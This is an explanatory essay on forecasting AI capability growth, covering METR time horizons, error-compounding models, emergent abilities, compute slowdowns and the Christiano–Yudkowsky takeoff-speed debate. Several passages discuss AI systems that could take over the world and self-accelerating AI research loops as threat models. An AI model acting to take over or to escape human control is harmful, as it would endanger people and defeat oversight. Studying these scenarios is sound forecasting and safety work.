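The philosopher Toby Ord applied the idea of a constant error rate to METR's measurements in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in the time a person would need. Its success rate then falls like the radioactivity of a sample, and its 50% time horizon *h* is its half-life. For a task that takes a person *t* minutes,

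*P* = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

Under the formula, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The formula also determines the horizon at every other success rate from the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.322, times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of the 50% horizon.

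The 80% prediction is easy to compare with METR's original results, which Ord reports for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and The Decoder reports for Claude Opus 4.5.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by the half-life model | 80% horizon from METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 93 minutes | 27 minutes |

Ord's constant-rate model fits Claude 3.7 Sonnet well but Opus 4.5 badly. It predicts that Opus 4.5 will fail 6% of the time on 27-minute tasks, whereas METR's curve gives 20%. Opus 4.5 is an extreme case, but other agents also fail on short tasks more often than a constant rate would suggest. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, compared with 3.1 times under Ord's formula.

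Some of the discrepancy may come from the measurement. METR (2026) explains in a January note on the limitations of its method that it reads both horizons off the same two-parameter curve. Improvement on very long tasks flattens the fitted curve, which can lower the 80% horizon even though the model has got no worse at short tasks. The forum post *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks that take people between one and four hours, so a few lucky or unlucky results matter a great deal.

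Ord later abandoned the constant rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) he accepted a reanalysis that used a more flexible curve,

*P* = exp(−(*t*/*s*)^*k*)

where *s* sets the scale and *k* sets how the failure rate changes. A value of 1 gives the half-life model, and a value below 1 means that failure becomes less likely the further an agent gets. The estimates were below 1 for every AI model and clustered around 0.6, while the estimate for people was 0.37. With *k* at 0.6, the predicted 80% horizon for Opus 4.5 drops from 93 minutes to 44, which is closer to 27 but still too long. An exact match would need *k* to be about 0.48, yet the estimate for Opus 4.5 was similar to those for other models. Ord says that this puzzles him and that the data may simply be too noisy.

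### Do differences between tasks explain the gap?

A constant failure rate on each task can look like a falling one when researchers average over tasks of unequal difficulty. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper. Suppose that 70% of tasks are easy for an agent, with a half-life of ten hours, and the other 30% are hard, with a half-life of 21 minutes. The agent's failure rate stays constant during each task. Averaged over all tasks, it succeeds 80% of the time at 27 minutes and 50% of the time at 289 minutes. These times exactly match Opus 4.5's 80% and 50% horizons. Most of the early failures are on hard tasks, and almost all the longer successes are on easy ones.

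Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves more generally that failure rates which stay constant during each task but differ between tasks can produce METR's curve whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. For Opus 4.5, the ratio is about a tenth. But rates that rise or fall during each task could produce the same curve, so its shape cannot show whether agents become more reliable as a task goes on, and Ord's revised conclusion does not follow from the data he used.

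There is good evidence that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. METR's GPT-5 agent, for example, always solved some tasks near its time horizon and always failed others. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that in 83% of cases a model's repeated attempts at a task all succeeded or all failed, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the attempts were independent.

Zhao used these repeated attempts to estimate how the failure rate changes within a task, and found no model for which it clearly falls. For all five frontier models in METR's original data, the rate seemed to rise. In the newer data, three of the five frontier models that allowed the strictest comparison showed a rise, but none of ten did when Zhao used only tasks on which METR had timed people. A rise could mean that early mistakes cause later ones, as in the running totals, or that difficulty for AI grows faster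 than the time people need. These results weaken the case for a falling rate more than they establish a rising one. They come from a single-author preprint for which AI assistants did much of the mathematics and code, and they depend on assumptions that METR's data cannot test.

Researchers also disagree about how much these differences affect the 80% horizon. Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, estimated the difficulty of each task separately. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, he estimated an 80% horizon of 21 minutes on tasks of average difficulty for their length, but only 0.8 minutes on tasks picked at random, because the hardest tasks pull the average down. He concluded that METR overstated 80% horizons roughly tenfold. METR's researchers replied that their curve already combines easy and hard tasks, and Moss conceded that he had misdescribed their method. A statistician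 who works with METR built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The statistician suspected that Moss had mistaken errors in the estimated human times for real differences in difficulty.

Differences between tasks can therefore explain the whole gap for Opus 4.5, though nobody has shown that they do. Researchers could test this by running agents repeatedly on shorter and longer versions of the same task, as *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* did with artificial tasks. Until then, forecasters should use measured 80% horizons rather than multiply the 50% horizon by 0.322.

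Estimates of 99% horizons are almost pure guesswork. Ord notes that his revised curve fits the data about as well as METR's but gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long.

METR finds that the 80% horizon grows at nearly the same rate as the 50% horizon, so it follows with a fairly constant delay. If the 80% horizon is four to six times shorter, it is two to two and a half doublings behind. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, models would reach 80% success on tasks of a given length seven to nine months after reaching 50%.

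### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Compounding is also central to an older dispute about sudden progress. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues described abilities that larger language models had and smaller ones lacked. For example, models scored near zero on a test of three-digit addition and similar sums through large increases in training computation, then improved sharply. Wei and colleagues argued that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from the results of smaller models.

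Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring created the sudden rise. Many of the tests gave credit only when the whole answer was correct. Suppose an answer has ten digits, and a model's accuracy on each digit improves steadily:

| Accuracy on each digit | Chance that all ten are correct |
|---|---|
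| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

On a test of 100 questions, the model with 50% accuracy would probably score zero, the same as a model with no ability. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers to arithmetic problems, the scores of GPT-3 models rose smoothly with size. They also found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on a large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, one all-or-nothing and the other for multiple-choice questions. Wei and colleagues had warned that all-or-nothing scoring could disguise gradual improvement, but they thought this was only part of the explanation.

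Later work still found some sudden gains. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), by Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, compared models by how well they predicted text rather than by size. On some tests, performance stayed at the level of guessing until prediction error fell below a certain value, and then improved. This pattern appeared even when the scoring gave partial credit.

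Schaeffer and colleagues were right that a sudden rise in a score need not mean a sudden change inside a model. But users often care about the all-or-nothing result, since a bank transfer with nine of the ten account digits correct still goes to the wrong account. The 500-step project is also all-or-nothing, on a larger scale. Forecasters who record only complete successes will be surprised by a sudden rise that they could have seen coming by measuring partial success.

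### What do longer runs add?

Mistakes compound when any one of them spoils the result. They matter less when an agent can keep its best attempt and try again, as it can when making a program faster. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied how much agents gain from more time on such work. It tracked ten models on 71 research and engineering tasks in ten categories, recording the best verified score so far at regular points in each run.

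Average scores rose in every category throughout the runs, but fewer and fewer models accounted for the gains. The average rose from 38.3 points out of 100 at the end of the first interval to 44.9 at the end of the run. The share of models that improved on a given task fell from 83% in the first interval to 48% in the last. The extra 6.6 points took two and a half to three times as much running time.

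Models also differed in when they improved. On one group of tasks about optimising computer systems, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro had made at least 91% of their later gains by 60% of the time limit, compared with 71.5% for GLM 5.2. In formal mathematics, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had similar early scores that later diverged. An early score alone is therefore a poor predictor of a model's score after a longer run.

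The gains were still fairly predictable. Zheng and colleagues fitted curves to the early part of the runs and predicted later category averages with a typical error of 2.3 points, compared with 3.1 when assuming no further progress. They also designed a rule for stopping runs that no longer seemed worth continuing, which saved about a third of the time and lowered the score by 2–3% in a replay of past runs.

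The researchers recorded only the best result so far, so a score could never fall. An agent that found a good solution in the second hour and ruined it in the fifth would keep full credit. A user without a program to check each version might receive the ruined one.

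## Why expect steady gains, and what could slow them?

Forecasters who expect steady gains mostly reason from how people develop technology. Someone usually builds a weak version of a technology before a strong one, many small improvements add up to a smooth curve, and AI companies have increased their computing power at a regular rate for years. By the same reasoning, progress would slow if inputs such as computing power grew more slowly.

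### A weaker version comes first

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that it is easier to work out how to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself. He therefore expected that before anyone builds an AI system that transforms the world, someone will build a slightly less capable one with almost as large an effect. From this he predicted that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The four-year doubling would give people some warning, though it would itself be extraordinary, since output takes about 23 years to double at 3% annual growth.

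Investors' incentives are one reason to expect steady gains. If a company can raise enough money to train a system that could take over the world, another company could probably have spent half as much six months earlier on a system that couldn't take over the world but would radically transform it. The profits from that earlier system would have been enormous, so investors have a strong reason to fund systems of intermediate power.

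Human evolution looks like a counterexample to steady gains, because our brains resemble those of chimpanzees, yet only humans build power stations. Christiano replies that evolution never selected chimpanzees for technological usefulness, whereas AI developers always aim for usefulness. If a general ability is valuable, they will accept higher costs or slower systems to get a crude form of it early.

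### Forerunners that barely work

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, went through the essay line by line in September 2021 and then debated it with Christiano. He agreed that weaker versions of a technology come first, but thought they may have almost no effect until one works. The Wright brothers' earlier prototypes did not fly at a fifth of the speed of their first successful aeroplane. A year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency with 95% of its ideas was handling 10% as many transactions.

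His clearest example is the first nuclear reactor to sustain a chain reaction. An hour earlier, the same pile of uranium and graphite had almost sustained one. A small change in the average number of neutrons that each neutron leads to in the next generation can determine whether the reaction dies out or grows. If the average is 0.999, a reaction that starts with a million neutrons will have about 45 left after 10,000 generations. If the average is 1.001, it will have about 22 billion.

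History has examples of both steady and sudden progress. Early guns were worse than crossbows in most ways and improved over centuries. Sudden advances seem to happen mainly when few people are working on a problem, as with powered flight, or when physics allows no partial success, as with the atomic bomb. AI attracts huge investment, so the first condition no longer applies. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about whether the second does. Yudkowsky thinks the gap between chimpanzees and humans strongly suggests that a small change in design can produce a very wide range of abilities.

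Christiano also accepts that new methods overtake old ones, but says they usually start out worse, improve faster and pass the old ones at an ordinary pace. Cars, for example, were bad for years before they replaced horses. His critics reply that bad cars attract little money, but that money and talent move in quickly once cars become competitive, so an investor in horse carriages could be ruined even though cars had existed for years.

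Reasoning models had a crude forerunner in prompts that asked a model to write out its steps, yet o1 arrived about 16 months ahead of the earlier trend on the Epoch index. A forerunner therefore doesn't guarantee smooth progress. But rivals released similar models within months, and progress since then has been steady, which is closer to what Christiano expected. Yudkowsky's main claim is about a more general system than any that existed in 2021, so the record of weaker systems can't refute it.

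### How small steps and growing inputs make a smooth curve

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces the dispute over takeoff speeds to a 2008 debate between the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky. Hanson expected an AI revolution to resemble the agricultural and industrial ones, in which each invention made the next one possible, as gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways.

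A single method typically follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, then hardly at all. If developers keep finding new methods while the old ones level off, overall performance can still rise smoothly. Christiano has made an informed guess that, for algorithms people care about, about 90% of progress comes from fairly smooth improvement and 10% from big jumps.

The inputs to AI progress have grown smoothly too. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much computing power OpenAI used for research and training from 2018 to 2025. On a logarithmic chart, these estimates and the time horizons of OpenAI's models both lie close to straight lines, with almost the same slope.

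*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also uses an estimate that better algorithms account for 46% of the growth in time horizons (plausible range 31% to 71%) and additional computing power accounts for the rest. The two are hard to separate because researchers need computing power to test new algorithms.

### If computing power grows more slowly

Whitfill and colleagues built their model around that dependence. Let *Y* be the time horizon, *C* the computing power used to train a model, *E* the computing power used for experiments, and *A* the efficiency of the algorithms. The first equation is

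*Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*)

It makes twice as efficient an algorithm worth as much as twice the computing power. The function *F*, which turns this combined quantity into a time horizon, can have almost any smooth shape. The second equation describes how fast algorithms improve:

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−*β*) × *E*^*λ*

More experiments bring faster improvement, and a positive *β* means that each further proportional improvement is harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* shows that the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *E*^*λ* ÷ *A*^*β*. That rate stays constant only if the numerator and denominator grow equally fast, so *A* must grow at *λ*/*β* times the rate of *E*.

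Whitfill and colleagues then assume that training and experiments take fixed shares of a company's computing power. Faster growth in the total therefore speeds up both *C* and *A* in proportion. Since horizons and computing power each grew at a constant rate between 2019 and 2025, a given percentage increase in *A* × *C* must have produced the same percentage increase in the horizon throughout. If this continues,

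future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth)

with growth counted in doublings per year.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that 1% more effective computing power lengthens the horizon by about 0.454%, and they quote an estimate of 0.95 for *λ*/*β*. The ratio in the formula is then 0.454 × 1.95, or about 0.89. At that ratio, the horizon doubles every 6.8 months if computing power quadruples every year, and every 13.6 months if computing power only doubles every year.

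Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of the theory on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members use the same training methods but different amounts of computing power. Horizons rose with computing power in a nearly straight line on logarithmic scales. A single slope for all 30 data points explained about 91% of the variation within the groups, or 95% after correcting for how efficiently each model's training divided computing power between model size and amount of text. They don't consider the test decisive, because it covers only two families and the line flattened slightly at the top.

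The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030, as reported by The Information in September 2025. In these projections, computing power grows at about its historical rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. AI would then complete month-long tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability seven years later than the trend suggests.

A slowdown delays later milestones more. If the growth rate halved at the start of 2028, a milestone expected one year after that would take two years, and one expected seven years after would take fourteen. Milestones that require 80% success on tasks of a given length are also delayed more than those that require 50%, because models reach them later. If the slight flattening in the Llama and Qwen data is real, the delays become much longer. For example, the delay for week-long tasks at 50% reliability rises from two years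 to seven.

The model assumes that computing power is the only input to better algorithms, so a million AI researchers would not speed up progress without more chips. This assumption rules out a self-sustaining research feedback loop, so the forecast is not evidence against one. Adding human researchers to the equations makes little difference. When Whitfill and colleagues do this, halving the growth of computing power reduces horizon growth by 45% instead of 50%.

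The seven-year figure also depends on how long horizons get before the slowdown. The comparison uses OpenAI's models up to 2025, whose horizons doubled about every seven months. Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of 70 minutes in February 2026, about 7.1 doublings short of one work month (160 hours). At seven months per doubling, models would reach a one-month horizon in spring 2030, well into the slowdown. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, they would reach it in spring 2028, when the slowdown has barely begun, and the delay would almost disappear.

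### Was reinforcement learning a one-time boost?

The faster pace since 2024 may be temporary. The February 2026 forum post that put growth in time horizons at tenfold a year attributes much of it to reinforcement learning, which at first used only a small share of training compute. A company could increase that share many times over without buying more chips, but not indefinitely.

Suppose a company's total training compute quadruples each year and reinforcement learning starts at 1% of it. If reinforcement learning compute grows fortyfold a year, it uses 10% of the total after one year and all of it after two. From then on it can grow no faster than the total, so its growth falls from fortyfold to fourfold a year. A real company would stop raising the share well before 100%, so the slowdown would come sooner.

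According to the post's forecast, progress will slow during 2026, and time horizons will return to doubling every seven months in 2027. Models would keep their earlier gains. After two years of doubling every 3.5 months, horizons would be about ten times longer than after two years at the slower rate, or about two years ahead of the slower trend.

AI podcast host Dwarkesh Patel is even more doubtful about reinforcement learning in his essay *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. In the initial stage of training, prediction errors fall along a regular curve as computing power increases, but there is no well-established public curve like this for reinforcement learning. Patel cites Toby Ord's estimate that a gain comparable to the step from one numbered GPT model to the next would take about a million times more reinforcement learning.

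METR's measurements since the post are only a partial check. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these values from METR's data file as of 6 October 2026, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon (hours) | 80% horizon (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 (2.7–10.4) | 49 (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 (3.3–13.6) | 66 (32–132) |
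| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 (5.3–60.6) | 70 (27–170) |

Starting from Opus 4.5, a seven-month doubling time gives 6.2 hours by Opus 4.6's release, and a 3.5-month doubling time gives 7.9 hours. The measured 12 hours is above both, but its uncertainty interval includes them.

Later evidence favours the faster rate. The best models would have reached 16 hours in November 2026 if the doubling time were seven months, and in May 2026 if it were 3.5 months. METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, along with its warning about values above 16 hours. METR's November update, based on longer tasks, gives a doubling time of 3.6 months. The Epoch index, which the post used to confirm the acceleration, had also shown no slowdown by September.

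The 50% horizon doubled between GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6, but the 80% horizon rose by only 6%. One reader of the post thought that 80% horizons had returned to their older, slower growth after o3 in April 2025, but the intervals are too wide to confirm this.

The post expected a slowdown to begin in 2026 and the older rate to return fully in 2027. The slowdown had therefore not clearly appeared by November, but a doubling time estimated over several years could hide a change in the last few months.

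The boost is also a problem for Whitfill and colleagues' formula, which assumes a constant ratio between growth in horizons and growth in computing power. Horizons started to grow about twice as fast in 2024, but according to the post, computing power did not. If the change was temporary, the older ratio may return and their forecast would become more relevant. Slower growth in computing power will matter less than the formula implies if developers keep finding improvements of this kind.

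### Fitting an S-curve instead

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) argues that the slowdown may already be visible in METR's data. The paper fits an S-curve to the horizons of 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The curve's inflection point, after which the horizon's daily gain in minutes shrinks, was 6 June 2025. METR had put any such point far in the future.

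The table shows why early data cannot reveal a ceiling. It compares steady doubling every four months, starting from five hours, with two S-curves that begin at nearly the same rate but level off at 100 and 1,000 hours.

| Months later | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 hours | Ceiling of 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 hours | 5.0 hours | 4.8 hours |
| 8 | 20 hours | 20 hours | 17 hours |
| 16 | 80 hours | 74 hours | 44 hours |
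| 24 | 320 hours | 242 hours | 76 hours |

The three curves differ by at most 5% at the start and by a factor of four two years later. METR estimates Opus 4.5's horizon at about five hours, with an interval of 2.7 to 10.4 hours. No analysis of data that uncertain could tell the curves apart at the start. Ge and colleagues agree that the data alone can't rule out either an exponential or a plateau.

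Ge and colleagues' S-curve fits much better than METR's exponential by the measure they report, with an average squared error of 27 against 340. But this measure counts errors in minutes, so only the newest models, which have the longest horizons, affect it much. Predicting zero for GPT-4's five-minute horizon adds 29 to the sum of squares, while missing GPT-5's 138 minutes by only 15% adds more than 400. METR fits its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons, which gives a 15% error the same weight for any model. The S-curve also has an extra adjustable parameter, and nobody tested either curve on new data. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair for these reasons.

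Later models offer a better test, and their results contradicted the simple S-curve within its first year. An S-curve of this kind levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. On METR's original tasks, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and GPT-5 had 138 minutes that August. The curve must have been near that range at its inflection point in June, which puts its ceiling at roughly three to four and a half hours. METR measured Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes, nearly five hours, in December 2025. That estimate was very uncertain on its own, but Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview then had much longer horizons.

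Ge and colleagues also proposed a second model, which deserves more attention because it explains why growth might stop. It multiplies two S-curves:

horizon = *γ*₁ × base ability × (1 + *γ*₂ × reasoning ability)

Base ability comes from larger models and better data, and reasoning ability comes from training models to write a chain of thought. As base ability levels off, reasoning ability can keep the product of the two growing. Ge and colleagues prove that the product of several S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points grows exponentially at first, then more slowly as each curve levels off, and finally plateaus. Hanson and Christiano's account of smooth progress has the same structure, except that they expect new S-curves to keep arriving. Ge and colleagues note that someone who extends METR's trend is also assuming this, perhaps without realising it.

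The two-part model places the inflection point for base ability in November 2024 and for reasoning ability in June 2026. Its forecast stays close to METR's original seven-month doubling trend until about July 2026, then falls below it. That trend was already too low, since extending it from Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives about three hours for February 2026, when Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours. METR's November update does not show the expected plateau either.

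Base ability seems to have kept growing as well. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that OpenAI's September 2026 model has a 50% horizon of probably 15 to 40 minutes when it has to answer without a chain of thought. Earlier that year, the same researchers had expected such horizons to pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly all of their tasks, and reinforcement learning may also improve answers given without visible steps. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with a base ability that began levelling off in 2024.

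Ge and colleagues call continued exponential growth plausible and present their own forecast as an alternative rather than a refutation. The version for the ICML machine-learning conference makes a stronger claim in its title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, and the evidence does not support that claim. Their call for more rigorous tests of AI forecasts is more convincing. The dates in their model have not held up well, but they are still right that growth will slow if researchers stop finding improvements as large as reasoning.

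### Buying skills one at a time

Patel has a different reason to expect slower progress. AI companies pay an industry of suppliers to build training exercises in which models practise tasks such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. A person can learn a new program at work without rehearsing every program in advance. Patel argues that this preparation would be pointless if models were close to learning that way, so the spending suggests that they are not.

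He quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who thinks benchmark gains partly reflect billions of dollars paid to doctors, scientists and other experts for questions, answers and worked reasoning. Millidge compares this to the expert systems of earlier decades, which relied on specialists' knowledge written down as rules. Models now learn by imitating examples that specialists supply. He has moved his own forecasts somewhat later as a result. Sourbut (2026), in *A (Slightly) Mechanistic Theory for Exponentially Increasing AI Time Horizons?*, also suspects that the growth in time horizons comes mostly from data, though he says he is unsure.

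Patel illustrates the burden of training AI for each task separately with a conversation between a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist had been examining slides to decide whether each dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher answered that image classification is a standard problem and that training a model for it would be easy. Patel argues that each laboratory prepares its slides differently and that the next small task would require another round of training. Most jobs contain hundreds of such tasks, and they change from day to day.

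One reply is that a company should teach a model common tools once, rather than have every copy relearn them for every customer. Patel accepts this for browsers and command lines but not for knowledge specific to each workplace. Another reply is that the present approach only has to produce an automated AI researcher, which could then discover how to make models learn as people do. Patel finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that researchers have failed to solve for decades. He adds that a company confident in this plan would not teach its models to make PowerPoint slides.

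A commenter on his essay suggests that models might not need to learn like people. With enough varied training, they could learn to handle unfamiliar situations by taking notes as they work. Thousands of copies could also gather experience, build new exercises and train their successors. Together they might need a thousand times more data than a person and still learn a job sooner. The commenter concedes that this would not work for skills such as winning a war, which nobody can practice a thousand times.

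The measurements partly support Patel and Millidge, since progress accelerated on programming and mathematics but not on WeirdML. But models have also improved at disguised planning problems and the private games of ARC-AGI-3. These gains show that a skill can extend beyond the exact examples a company paid for, though they do not prove that models can learn freely, because developers may have trained on similar puzzles.

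Patel expects the missing ability, learning on the job, to arrive gradually. He predicts that some company will release a first, limited form, that rivals will copy it within months, and that reaching the human level may take another five to ten years. He also expects diminishing returns. The first thousand copies of an AI consultant would learn a lot from their clients, but the millionth would rarely meet a problem that none of the others had seen.

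## Why expect a sudden breakthrough?

A sudden breakthrough in AI could happen in two ways. Researchers could find a new method that gives models an ability they now lack, such as learning on the job, which could cause a jump on a particular date. Or AI systems could speed up AI research until each improvement arrives sooner than the one before. This feedback loop would accelerate progress, and a sharp enough acceleration would feel much like a jump to people living through it. The loop is easier to study than a new method because AI companies already use AI in their research. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic in 2026 measuring the effect.

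### The last missing piece

Suppose an AI system can do nine tenths of an accountant's work in seconds, but the last tenth requires knowledge of the client that the system can't learn. The accountant can serve ten times as many clients. If next year's model can do the last tenth as well, the firm no longer needs the accountant, and only the supply of computers limits how many clients it can serve. Automating the last tenth therefore has a much larger effect than automating any earlier tenth. Someone who agrees with Patel that models cannot learn on the job could expect a jump for this reason, although Patel expects the ability to learn on the job to arrive gradually.

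AI Impacts considers a similar argument in its review of reasons to expect a jump near human-level AI. A machine can replace a person only when it is good enough at every part of the task, and by then it is probably far better than the person at some parts. For example, a car that is safe enough to drive itself everywhere might be vastly better than people at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety could jump when such cars become common.

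AI Impacts replies that new kinds of system often replace old ones, yet large jumps are rare. People also seldom have to hand over a whole task at once. Drivers already let a computer choose the route, so self-driving cars will not cause a jump in navigation. AI Impacts concedes that some abilities can't be shared this way, since a human driver can't use the fast reactions of a computer that drives dangerously. On-the-job learning seems to be a mixed case. People can make up for some of what a model fails to learn by writing notes and instructions for it, which brings part of the benefit early, but the work then can't continue until someone has written them.

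Heavy spending may also make the effect of a threshold more gradual. AI Impacts imagines guns that become a hundred times more useful once their bullets travel slightly faster than 500 metres per second. If existing guns reach only 100 metres per second, manufacturers will spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to make the faster gun. Bullet speed jumps, but buyers get little more for their money. AI Impacts calls this a theoretical argument and is unsure how much evidence supports it. If the argument holds for AI, the first model that learns on the job might cost almost as much to run as the workers it replaces, and its economic effect would grow as the price fell.

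Some people expect a jump because a company that has trained one system to do a whole job could soon run thousands of copies. AI Impacts points out that all software is easy to copy. A new audio player can reach every computer quickly, but it replaces one that was only slightly worse. Copying would magnify a jump, but something else would have to cause it.

### Human evolution, brain size and a simple idea

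AI Impacts responds to Yudkowsky's argument from the gap between chimpanzees and humans as Christiano does, by arguing that evolution was not selecting for what humans are good at. It adds that human success may owe less to individual minds than to groups that share inventions through language. A person who grew up alone could not build a power station. If language was the decisive step, the human jump is a weak reason to expect a similar one in AI, because language models learn from humanity's written record from the start.

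A more specific version of the argument is based on brain size. A human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's, and brain size also appears to correlate with intelligence among people. If a modest increase in size brings such large gains in intelligence, more hardware might do the same for AI. AI Impacts replies that if hardware helped that much, developers would already be using as much as they could get. Progress would jump only if they suddenly became able to use more.

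The record since then gives the brain-size argument little support. GPT-3 had more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2, a far larger gap than the one between the two brains, yet METR's time horizons still fit a fairly steady doubling from 2019. Parameters are only loosely comparable to brain size, so this is weak evidence about brains, though it is better evidence that developers can make models much larger without a break in the trend.

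A third argument is that intelligence rests on one fairly simple idea, which researchers might discover in a single step. Evolution produced human intelligence relatively quickly, and some people find it conceivable that a large class of intellectual work requires little beyond the mental moves used in the board game Go. AI Impacts replies that few of the many simple things people have discovered caused large jumps. It would find the argument compelling if intelligence were unusually simple even compared with other inventions, and if very simple inventions tended to cause jumps. Researchers may also have the idea already, in neural networks. Progress would then depend mostly on hardware and adjustment, which would normally bring steady gains.

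AI Impacts wrote its review around 2018, before GPT-2. It found no argument that raised the chance of a large jump above the very low rate for technology in general, but called the question open. It said it would raise its estimate if recent AI progress included a substantial jump on a measure that people had already been trying to improve. The o1 model partly meets that condition. It arrived about 16 months ahead of the earlier trend on the Epoch index, and developers had worked hard on many of the benchmarks behind that index. But AI Impacts was considering jumps of ten years or more. The o1 result is a reason to expect more jumps of about a year, but it provides very little evidence about bigger ones.

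### Would a new method arrive gradually?

Patel and Christiano both expect new methods to arrive gradually, and the history of reasoning models partly supports them. People who followed the research could see the method developing before o1, but benchmark scores alone gave no warning of the jump and the steeper trend that Epoch AI later found.

A new method could perform well from the start if it could draw on unused computing power. AI Impacts accepts that hardware could contribute to a jump if a newly discovered algorithm suddenly made more of it useful. For example, if a university team demonstrated on-the-job learning in a small, weak model, an AI company could apply the method to its largest model within months, using thousands of times as much computing power. The method would have had a crude forerunner, as Christiano predicts, but the performance of the best models could still jump.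 The size of the jump would depend on how much the method gained from the extra computing power, which nobody can measure before the method exists.

On-the-job learning might also be a breakthrough that is hard to see on the day of release. A model with this ability would start out knowing nothing about any particular workplace and improve over weeks or months of experience, so a benchmark run on the first day would miss most of the gain. To detect the gain, a forecaster would have to retest the same model on the same job after a month of work.

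### When does a feedback loop sustain itself?

The second route, the research feedback loop, doesn't depend on finding a missing ingredient. AI Impacts objects that feedback loops are common but very few become fast enough to dominate everything else. It would take the argument more seriously if a quantitative model of the loop implied very fast growth.

A simple model shows what that would require. Let *R* be all the research effort a laboratory has accumulated so far, and *A* its research productivity, meaning how much research its AI systems can do in a month. Suppose the two are related by

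*A* = *k* × *R*^*r*

where *k* is a constant and *r* is the number of times productivity doubles whenever cumulative effort doubles. Suppose also that AI does all the research, on a fixed number of chips. The effort added each month is then proportional to *A*. Each doubling of *R* takes twice as much new effort as the last, so the loop speeds up only if productivity more than doubles in the meantime. This happens when *r* is greater than 1.

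Suppose a laboratory has accumulated 100 units of research effort and adds 10 a month. For simplicity, assume its productivity changes only when cumulative effort has doubled. The first doubling takes ten months in every case.

If *r* is 2, productivity then quadruples, and the laboratory adds 40 units a month. The next doubling requires 200 units and takes five months. If *r* is 0.5, productivity rises by only 41%, to about 14 units a month, and the same 200 units take 14 months.

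| New effort needed | Months if *r* = 2 | Months if *r* = 1 | Months if *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 units | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 200 units | 5 | 10 | 14 |
| 400 units | 2.5 | 10 | 20 |
| 800 units | 1.25 | 10 | 28 |
| Productivity at the end, compared with the start | 256 times | 16 times | 4 times |

If *r* were 2, the formula would fit infinitely many doublings into 20 months. No laboratory could do that, because training runs take time and chips are limited, so *r* would have to fall at some point. The effects are much milder when *r* is only slightly above 1. At 1.1, each doubling takes about 7% less time than the one before, and it takes ten doublings for the pace to become twice as fast. A forecaster could easily mistake such a loop for steady exponential growth.

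The assumption that AI does all the research matters a great deal, because if people still do some of it, faster AI doesn't speed up their part. The fixed number of chips also matters, since researchers need computing power to test ideas. Whitfill and colleagues quote an estimate of 0.95 for a closely related ratio, just below the threshold, but their input is computing power for experiments rather than all research effort.

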